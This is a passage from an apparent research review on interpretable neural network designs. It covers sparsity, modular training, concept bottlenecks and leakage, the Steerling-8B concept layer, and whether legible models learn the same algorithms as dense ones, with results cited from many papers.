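The best evidence about performance in larger language models comes from research on making models faster. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters on general web text. They used ReLU neurons and added to the loss a penalty proportional to the average size of the activations. In a model with 5,632 neurons per layer, the penalty reduced the average number of active neurons from 911 to fewer than 30. Mean accuracy on seven benchmarks fell only from 46.4% to 46.2% in this model and from 49.1% to 48.8% in the largest. Performance began to suffer when fewer than about 0.5% of neurons were active.

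The loss rose by up to 2% at penalties the researchers considered safe, which may matter more than is apparent from the benchmarks. In the SoLU experiments, a change of 0.01 in loss was equivalent to changing the model's size by roughly 5%. By that rough conversion, a 2% rise in a loss of 2.5 would be like making the model about a fifth smaller. But specialised software let the largest sparse model run 20.5% faster and train 21.9% faster than its dense counterpart, so a developer could use the saved time to train a bigger model or train on more text.

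Unlike TopK, the penalty lets the number of active neurons vary from token to token. Tokens from web links, which often come before predictable text, activated few neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many more. This variation may help explain why performance held up so well, but it also means the average count understates how many neurons an analyst would have to examine on the most informative tokens. Cetin and colleagues studied efficiency and did not test whether the neurons became easier to interpret.

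Sparsity can even improve performance if the model doesn't have to calculate every neuron before choosing a few. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) uses a separate gating network to choose them. It gives each neuron a position in a grid and scores the rows and columns instead of the neurons, so a million neurons need only 2,000 scores. The neurons have no nonlinear function, and each layer uses a few groups of eight at a time. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design predicted text better than ordinary dense layers trained with the same total compute.

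Schug studied legibility only in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Similar words tended to select similar groups of neurons. For example, characters' names selected groups similar to one another, while punctuation marks selected different ones. This lets an analyst compare computations, but it doesn't establish that each neuron has a single role.

Designs like this use mixture-of-experts routing, so a dense model may be too weak a comparison. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model with nearly the same computation per token. In a standard mixture-of-experts layer, every selected expert adds to all 768 numbers in the residual stream. In their more legible design, each expert can change only one of those numbers, and 38 of the 768 experts run on each token. To measure legibility, they had a language model describe what each of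 the 768 outputs responded to, then scored how much better a description fitted its own output than it fitted a different output.

| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| One output per expert | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The legible design has a slightly lower loss and a much higher legibility score than the dense model. Its loss is 0.20 higher than that of the standard mixture of experts, so it gives the correct token about 82% as much probability. The dense model was also unusual. Its MLP layers were limited to 455 neurons to match the computation, fewer than the 768 numbers in its residual stream. A more typical design has several times as many neurons as numbers in the stream.

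The standard design's low legibility score applies to its outputs, which combine contributions from many experts. Its individual neurons may be more readable. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons inside mixture-of-experts models are much less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. So developers who adopted this architecture for efficiency may also have made individual neurons somewhat more legible without giving up performance.

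Nobody has yet measured how width, sparsity and legibility trade off in a large model trained on varied text. The Sparse Transformer's figures come from simple stories, which contain few of the rare names and facts that make superposition valuable, so broad data could require much more extra width. The gain in legibility could also be smaller. Tigges and colleagues' judge was right 95% of the time about neurons in an ordinary 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, while the Sparse Transformer's neurons scored 87%. The two tests used different passages and different models to write the descriptions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Applying the same test to sparse and ordinary models of that size, at equal loss and across both weak and strong activations, would show whether strictly limiting how many neurons fire at once still makes them much more legible.

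## What does it cost to impose modules or named concepts?

An analyst has less to read in a sparse network, but still has to work out what each part does and how the parts fit together. Developers can also push a network to divide into modules that someone could study separately, or require it to predict through a list of concepts chosen in advance. In small networks, modules have usually lowered accuracy only slightly. Requiring named concepts can also seem to lower accuracy very little, but often because the units that represent the concepts also carry other information.

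### Charging for long connections

The order of the neurons in a layer is normally arbitrary. If a researcher swaps two neurons along with all their connections, the outputs stay the same, so ordinary training has no tendency to put neurons that work together side by side. Brains do, because long nerve fibres take up energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, borrowed this idea for a method called brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position on a plane and add a charge for wiring to the loss:

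L = L_pred + λ × (sum of d × |w| over all connections).

L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss, |w| is the size of a weight, d is the length of its connection, and λ sets the strength of the pressure. A similar, smaller charge applies to each neuron's adjustable constant. The length is

d = A × |x − x′| + y,

where x and x′ are the two neurons' positions along their layers, from 0 to 1, and y is the distance between layers. In the experiments on mathematical formulas, A was 2 and y was 0.1. A connection straight to the next layer therefore had a length of 0.1, while one that crossed the full width had a length of 2.1 and cost 21 times as much for the same weight. If A is zero, all connections cost the same, which encourages sparsity but not modules.

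Small adjustments to the weights can get stuck in an arrangement that still has long connections, so every 200 steps the procedure tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer and keeps any swap that shortens the connections. The swaps don't change the network's predictions, so this part of the method doesn't reduce accuracy.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | With the wiring charge |
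|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared parts | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Small transformer inferring a slope | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The loss on the distance formula rose about elevenfold, and the network misread a third more digits. Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as slight, which is fair in absolute terms. The penalty on weights was still active at the end of training, and it shrinks useful weights as well as useless ones, so some of the extra loss might disappear if training continued without it.

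The modules often matched real structure in the task. When two formulas had no inputs in common, the network split into two separate parts. For the distance formula, a single neuron represented the quantity under the square root. But for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, the network formed three modules whose outputs seemed to be combined like votes. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, and studying one alone would not have explained how the network got its answers. Tiny changes to the starting weights also led to noticeably different wiring, so many modular solutions were available. All of these tasks were small enough to run on a laptop processor within two hours.

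### Keeping weights inside blocks

Another approach is to reward clusterability during training. Clusterability is the degree to which a network's neurons fall into groups with few connections between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks are often more clusterable than random ones, and that rewarding clusterability made small MLPs more clusterable with little reduction in accuracy.

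Ordinary networks aren't modular enough to study in pieces. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) found that pretrained models are highly unclusterable, so they added a loss term that encourages weights to stay within blocks of neurons. If two layers of 100 neurons each have four blocks of 25, only 2,500 of the 10,000 possible weights stay within a block. Forbidding the other 7,500 would severely restrict the network. The loss term is milder because training can keep a connection between blocks if it improves the predictions enough.

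On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the blocks learned smaller circuits that differed by category. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha and colleagues, 2025) develops the method further and argues that networks trained this way learn simpler functions. But the computation inside a block that matters for trucks and not for frogs may still be tangled, so an analyst who knows which block to look at still has to work out what it does.

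In language models, the closest equivalent to these blocks is the mixture of experts. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) designed one for legibility in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They wanted a very wide network with few active neurons, which takes too much computation to train directly. Their model, MoE-X, therefore divides the width among experts, keeps activations sparse within each expert, and favours the experts with the sparsest activations. On chess and ordinary text, it performed about as well as dense models and was much easier to interpret. A standard mixture of experts might have performed better, though. Mankash and colleagues' legible design beat a dense model but was well behind a standard mixture of experts with similar computation.

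The experts in standard mixture-of-experts models may already be meaningful modules. *The Expert Strikes Back* used automated methods to label and test hundreds of them, and concluded that they specialise in fairly narrow linguistic and semantic tasks, rather than in broad subjects or individual tokens. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders with about a million features per layer and counted how many experts dominated each feature. In every layer, more than half of the features had exactly one dominant expert. Developers already use this architecture, so they give up nothing extra to get this modularity.

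### Predicting through named concepts

With modules, researchers have to discover what each part does after training. A concept bottleneck fixes the meanings beforehand. In the version that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made standard, the prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a value for each named concept, and f predicts the answer from those values alone. Training requires examples with labels for the concepts as well as for the answer.

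Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. In independent training, f learns from the correct concept values that people supplied. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts f and g together to reduce the task error plus λ times the concept error, so it can change the concept values in ways that help the task.

They tested these methods on 36,369 knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from ten clinical signs, and on 11,788 bird photographs, where it identifies one of 200 species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray column below gives the typical error in the grade (root mean squared error).

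| Model | X-rays: error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error. Radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade, so the signs probably leave out little that matters. On the birds, the bottleneck models' error rates were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

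The last row is a fairer comparison, because that network had the same concept labels but didn't have to predict through them. The joint bottleneck did about as well as that network on x-rays and 3.7 points worse on birds. But when Koh and colleagues corrected some of the concept values that the bottleneck model had got wrong, its accuracy rose well above the ordinary network's. A hospital with a radiologist available to make such corrections might therefore prefer the bottleneck, even if it is less accurate without them.

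Labelling every example is another expense. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) explains that models such as CLIP have largely removed this expense for images, because they can score how well an image matches a concept's name.

### When a score carries more than its name

The joint model's advantage on birds may come from its slightly more accurate concept predictions, which had an average error of 3.1%, compared with 3.4% for the other bottlenecks. It may also come from extra information about the species in the concept scores, since training gave the concepts little weight (λ was 0.01).

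Researchers call this concept leakage. It is possible because most bottlenecks pass on soft scores, such as 0.85, instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a model has to distinguish four equally common species using a single concept, "red wing":

| Invented species | Does it have a red wing? | Model's score for "red wing" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 |
| B | Yes | 0.85 |
| C | No | 0.15 |
| D | No | 0.05 |

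If we round the scores, the model is right about the wing every time, so its concept accuracy is perfect. Its task accuracy is also perfect, because f can treat scores above 0.9 as A, those between 0.5 and 0.9 as B, and so on. But "it has a red wing" can't explain why the model chose A over B, since both species have one. If a person replaced the scores with the correct values, 1 and 0, the model would call every red-winged bird A and every other bird D, and half of its answers would be wrong.

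*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is the uncertainty about the species y, in bits. The first term is the uncertainty left when we know the true concept c, and the second is the uncertainty left when we also know the soft score ĉ. In the example, knowing the wing colour leaves two equally likely species, so the first term is 1 bit. Also knowing the score leaves only one species, so the second term is 0 and the leakage is 1 bit.

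Joint training rewards leakage, but the scores can leak without it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that computing a soft score preserves some of the input's structure. For example, species B might have a duller red wing, which would lower its score even if g is not trained to tell the species apart.

The same paper describes a demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model must classify a handwritten digit as odd or even. The bottleneck contains concepts for only two of the ten digits, one odd and one even. Correct yes-or-no values would determine the answer for those two digits and leave the model at chance on the other eight, for an accuracy of about 60%. Any higher accuracy has to come from leakage, and the soft scores did leak information about the other digits.

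Leakage also means that a concept's name may not describe the part of the input the model uses to predict it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

Ordinary evaluation can miss leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar concept and task accuracy but different amounts of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) suggests a more direct check, which is to train one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's predicted values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted values must contain information that the true values lack.

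### What it takes to stop the leaks

Independent training is the simplest remedy for leakage. Because f trains only on correct yes-or-no values for the bird attributes, it can't learn to exploit small differences between scores. On the bird task, this raised the error rate from 19.9% with joint training to 24.0%. Leakage may not account for all 4.1 points, though, because f also couldn't learn to correct for g's mistakes. Sequential training lets f do that and did no better, which suggests that the joint model gained mainly from changing the concept scores themselves.

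Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the four-species example, but accuracy would fall to 50%. It would also discard uncertainty that f should take into account. For example, a score of 0.6 may mean that the photograph is blurred. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* therefore tries to reduce leakage while keeping soft scores.

Ordinary training requires that each concept unit's value predict the concept, which doesn't limit what else the unit contains. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the reverse requirement, that the concept predict the unit's value. In the example, knowing only that a bird has a red wing doesn't reveal whether the score is 0.95 or 0.85, so this requirement would push the two scores together.

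Other designs allow some leakage. Concept embedding models (CEMs) give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, so more information can leak. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information predicted concepts carried about the answer than the true concepts did. The excess was 0.098 for a CEM and 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, though the researchers trained each design only once. ECBM, another design, had almost no leakage (0.002), but only because it predicted the answer directly from the image. A low leakage score is therefore evidence of legibility only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

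*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view of leakage. When a list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need unlisted information to be accurate. Blocking that information would make the model less accurate without improving the list. One alternative is to give the unlisted information its own labelled channel, so people can at least see how much the model depends on it.

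### Concept layers in language models

No list of concepts could cover everything a language model needs to write text, so developers nearly always add a side channel for information that has no named concept. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe one such design, CB-LLM, in their survey of legible designs. It is trained with an adversarial objective to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel, so the model can't use a hidden copy of them there, but the channel can still carry other information.

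Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, ran the largest test so far. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1.35 trillion tokens, according to its *Steerling-8B* (2026). The design and results below come from the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

Steerling runs an ordinary stack of 32 transformer layers, which produces a list of numbers h for each position. A concept layer then splits h into three parts:

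h = k + u + r.

The named part, k, combines 33,732 concepts that the company's software labelled throughout the training text. The unnamed part, u, combines 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels, and r is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so an analyst can calculate exactly how much each part raises or lowers the score of a possible next token.

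Guide Labs reports that 87.6% of the prediction passes through concepts and 12.4% through the remainder. The figure comes from

concept share = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|),

where K, U and R are the three parts' contributions to a token's score. It counts named and unnamed concepts together, so 87.6% is only an upper limit on the named share. Three invented predictions show how little the number reveals about the names:

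| Named (K) | Unnamed (U) | Remainder (R) | Token's score | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 91% |

In the last row, the named and unnamed parts cancel out, and the whole score equals the remainder's contribution.

People can name some of the unnamed concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Naming them is much the same task as naming features in an ordinary network.

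The remainder helps explain why the concept layer does so little harm. Because r is defined as h − k − u, the three parts always add up to h, so the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without a concept layer. Training still pushes the model to use the concept parts, because it randomly removes some of the remainder and trains the concept parts to replace it. But the finished model can use any information in h, whether or not that information has been named.

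Guide Labs also trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the remainder. The concept share rose to 100% by definition, but the loss was clearly higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag was about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance, and the company kept the remainder.

This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design with no remainder and reported benchmark results that almost overlapped with those of ordinary models. It called interpretability a "fixed tax" that doesn't grow with scale.

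The 2026 report makes a similar claim for the design with the remainder. In its IsoFLOP comparisons, the concept layer changes the rate at which loss improves with compute by a small amount that doesn't grow. Part of the overhead shrinks with model size, because the same concept library makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in Steerling. The report acknowledges that this makes the smallest concept models unusually inefficient, so the curves look steeper than they should. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest concept model in the comparison, and its loss was 2.72, compared with 2.61 in the company's better forecast.

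Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, and Guide Labs estimates that they used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These models also differ from Steerling in their training data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Isolating it would require comparing Steerling with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text with the same compute.

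### Do the names describe what the model uses?

Guide Labs recognises that leakage could make its concept names misleading. For example, a vector labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so an analyst could calculate exactly how much the vector contributed but misunderstand why.

The company's main protection is teacher forcing, which replaces some of the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training, much as independent training does. On the smaller model, the researchers compared a version that used teacher forcing half of the time throughout training with one that phased it out. An AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promoted most strongly. The first version scored about 3.7 and the second about 2.6. Both had about the same loss and benchmark scores, so those measures did not reveal that the names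 had become less accurate.

For Steerling itself, the company began by using correct labels every time, reduced this to half the time by the midpoint of the main training run, and kept it there until a final stage, when it phased the labels out. Steerling's rating afterwards was 3.77, so meanings that form early may persist after the labels are removed.

A forum post about *Steerling-8B* objects that training the model's concepts to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts have no effect on its decisions. The company's steering tests provide some evidence against the strongest version of this worry. Adding a concept's vector to the model's activations raised the concept's presence in the text from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the text was less fluent than when the researchers asked for the concept in the prompt, and roughly a third of the concepts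 never became active at any strength. Extra training on steering had little effect on benchmarks and raised the combined score for concept and fluency to 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved before that training.

Steering shows that a vector can influence the text, but not that the model normally uses it as its name suggests. A stricter test would swap in correct labels, as in the four-species example, while holding the unnamed parts fixed.

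Even perfectly accurate names would describe only the last step. The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers, and Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable. When Steerling answers a question about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the concept layer can show that "Risk and Danger" contributed to the answer, but not how the earlier layers computed that risk was relevant. Those layers can still use any algorithm that an ordinary transformer could.

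## Do legible models learn different algorithms or tidier versions of the same ones?

Sparsity can constrain every layer of a network, unlike a concept layer at the end, so it could change the algorithm itself. A sparse model that gives the same answers as a dense one might follow the same steps with less overlap between them, or it might follow different steps. If the steps are the same, an analyst can learn about the dense model by studying the sparse one. If they differ, the two models may fail on different inputs, and an explanation of one could be wrong for the other.

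### Two circuits from weight-sparse models

The string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

In the code given to the model, the opening quotation mark shares a token with the bracket before it, so the token is either `("` or `('`. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both tokens, so it detects that a string has opened. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so its sign shows whether the quotation mark is double or single.

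An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. Attention heads compare a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position, and copy a value from the positions where the two match well. Here the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the detector neuron, and the value comes from the type neuron. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies the sign of the type neuron's value there. A positive sign makes the model favour a double closing mark, and a negative sign makes it favour a single one. The model does not count the marks of each type.

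The other circuit decides whether a Python list should end with `]` or `]]`. Each opening bracket writes a signal to the residual stream. An attention head that gives every token the same weight then averages this signal over all the text so far:

depth signal ∝ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens).

A later head promotes `]]` only if the average exceeds a threshold. A programmer would probably keep a running count instead, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The average works on typical lists, but the invented numbers below show two ways to make it fail, assuming a threshold of 0.075.

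| Invented input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]` |

The unpruned sparse model made both mistakes. On long lists, its errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal, which is good evidence that the model uses this average.

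### Do dense models work the same way?

Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found this weakness by studying a sparse model, so its appearance in dense models suggests that they average over brackets too. But a dense model could fail for another reason. For example, long nested lists may be rare in the training code, so that a model learns to predict a single bracket after a long list. A better test would lengthen the text before the list without changing the list. If the dense model averages over all the preceding text, it should still make the mistake. Researchers could also look inside the dense model for a head that computes the average.

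Sparse and dense models predict some of the same tokens badly, and Gao and colleagues also treat this overlap as preliminary evidence that the models behave similarly. It is weaker evidence that they share an algorithm, because much of a token's difficulty comes from the text. No model can reliably guess a variable name that appears for the first time, whatever algorithm it uses. Two dense models overlap about as much as a sparse and a dense model do, but they might not share an algorithm either.

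In the most direct comparison, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense model that has already been trained. Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, what they call a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation, as well as predictions that match the dense model's when one model processes the text up to a certain layer and the other takes over from there.

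A bridge lets researchers edit the dense model using a single understandable unit of the sparse one:

dense edit = s × (target activation − actual activation) × d,

where d is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the unit, and s sets the strength of the edit, from 0 to 1. In one experiment, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type unit to the value it would have for a single mark and carried the change across. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another, they edited a unit that tracks whether a line began with a word such as `while`, after which Python expects a colon. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was smaller.

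These edits are evidence that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark and uses it later. They don't show what a sparse model would have learned by itself, because this one was trained to correspond to the dense model. The bridges also compare the models only between layers, so the computation within a layer could still differ. But the results suggest that a sparse model can follow some of a dense model's intermediate steps, so sparsity doesn't always force a different algorithm.

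### Compressing a legible layer

Korznikov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, compressing a legible layer into a dense one. They took a layer of their Sparse Transformer, in which 8 of 8,192 neurons are active on each token, and trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce its outputs. The copy was fairly accurate, missing roughly 8% of the variation in the outputs (a normalised squared error of 0.078).

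The researchers then measured which neurons in the two layers tended to be active together. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron had four unrelated roles: predicting body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

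The figure of 150 may be too high. Eight sparse neurons are active on every token, and this measure credits all of them when a dense neuron fires, even if only one is responsible. The weights give independent evidence of mixing, though. A dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of its associated sparse neurons, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairings. (A similarity of 1 would mean that the two pointed in exactly the same direction.)

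This experiment shows that a tangled layer can be a compressed version of a legible one. We can't conclude that ordinary dense models are compressed versions of the legible models that sparse training would produce, because the dense layer learned only to copy the sparse layer. A dense layer trained on text might have learned something else.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that two layers can have almost the same outputs but noticeably different features. They trained a transcoder to imitate the original sparse layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number allowed to be active. Its normalised error was 0.01, but the vectors its features added to the residual stream had an average similarity of 0.71 to the closest true ones. A sparse autoencoder, which works from the layer's outputs alone, had an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.47. Accurate outputs therefore don't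 show that a legible replacement has the same internal units as the original.

### The clock and the pizza

The evidence is stronger that a network's design can change its algorithm in a task with a simple mathematical structure, such as modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a limit, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with a limit of 59.

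Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle. The number a goes at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59,

and k is a whole number that determines the order of the numbers around the circle. On an ordinary clock face, each hour is 30° further round than the last.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° after a full turn, so the answer is 1. The network has to do this with coordinates instead of angles, using identities such as

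cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb.

This requires multiplying a number that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do. The network then scores every candidate answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead. On a clock face, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre:

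| Pair | Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | None | 0 |

Doubling 15° gives 30°, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same position, one o'clock. A network can double an angle t approximately, without multiplying its inputs, because

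|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The score for each candidate is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the network less confident about numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and if the midpoint is at the centre, that circle gives no information about the sum. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it was right only 32.8% of the time. With three circles it was right 91.4% of the time, and the complete network was always right. A clock network was always right with three circles.

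To see what selects between the algorithms, the researchers varied the attention rate, α:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × equal attention to every position.

One-layer networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm when α was near 0 and the clock algorithm when α was near 1. Wider networks needed a higher α to switch to the clock. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the difference.

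Equal attention is simpler to inspect than learned attention, though Zhong and colleagues did not introduce it to make networks legible. The network with equal attention learned the algorithm they consider less intuitive, so making one component easier to read could make the whole algorithm harder to recognise. Many networks learned neither algorithm in a clean form. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, and the researchers left the rest mostly unexplained.

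### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied hundreds of networks, analyzing neurons in groups instead of one at a time. In pizza networks, the inputs to a group of neurons form a filled disc, as midpoints do. They found the same disc in networks with learned attention, including the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published.

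Networks with equal attention and networks with learned attention were only about 0.02 apart on a statistical measure of how differently their neurons behave. Both were about 0.1 from a network without attention that adds the two numbers' representations. One design, which received the two representations side by side instead of combined, differed clearly. It could therefore keep both angles separate, and its neurons' inputs formed the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard even this as a version of the same solution, since flattening the doughnut in the right way produces the disc. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice.

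The disagreement is partly about whether to classify a network by its outputs or its internals. Zhong and colleagues' main measure, distance irrelevance, uses the outputs. It is low if the network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. But a network might take midpoints in its early layers, as the pizza algorithm does, and then remove most of the effect of distance by combining several circles. Its outputs would then look like a clock network's despite the pizza algorithm inside.

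Output formulas can also be misleading, because an analyst who tests only one could get a good fit with the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in outputs from a perfect pizza algorithm, and vice versa. The paper's networks, trained with several different weight-update rules, all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, so changing the rule did not move them towards the pizza algorithm.

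Whether two models count as using the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all follow the same general plan, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 must be 14. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of likely candidates, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them.

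At this level, a constraint that turned a clock network into a pizza network would not have changed the algorithm. The finer level still matters for predicting mistakes. After the researchers removed most of the circles, the pizza network failed on pairs of numbers at particular distances from each other, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on distance.

### Models that convert into Python

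*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) takes a stricter approach, allowing only computations that translate directly into code. It divides the residual stream into separate named variables. Each attention head reads particular variables and either uses an explicit rule to choose one position to copy from or counts the positions that match. Each MLP acts as a lookup table. After training, software converts the model into an equivalent Python program, which a person can step through with an ordinary debugger.

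A choice such as which variable to read is all or nothing, which makes it hard to learn by small adjustments. Training therefore starts with a weighted mixture of the options and gradually shifts the weight until nearly all of it is on one.

This constraint would rule out the bracket circuit in its original form, because these heads can't average over the context. A Transformer Program could count the brackets instead, and the count would not shrink as a list got longer. For this task, the constraint might push a model towards a more reliable algorithm.

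On short inputs, Transformer Programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks, including sorting and reversing a sequence, but reached only 75.7% at listing symbols by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, except those that involve counting how often symbols occur, which the programs' built-in counting heads may make easier. The gap grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. At finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, a Transformer Program scored 76.1 on a standard measure that combines precision and recall, while an ordinary transformer scored 70.5.

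Friedman and colleagues think the main problem is training, because they can write programs by hand that obey the constraints and solve many of these tasks perfectly. The learned programs also differ from handwritten ones. A handwritten sorting program needs two layers with one attention head each, but the best learned model used three layers with eight heads each. In a smaller learned sorting program, one head attended to a 1 for early positions and a 4 for later ones, then made those symbols more likely there. The program sorted short sequences with over 99% accuracy by combining many such rules of thumb.

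In a follow-up, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found larger weaknesses. They point out that earlier studies scored each output symbol separately. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right, then tried to improve the programs by changing the training examples.

| Task | Symbols right | Whole answers right | Whole answers right after changes to training |
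|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| List symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% |
| Add two numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% |
| Add two numbers, with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% |

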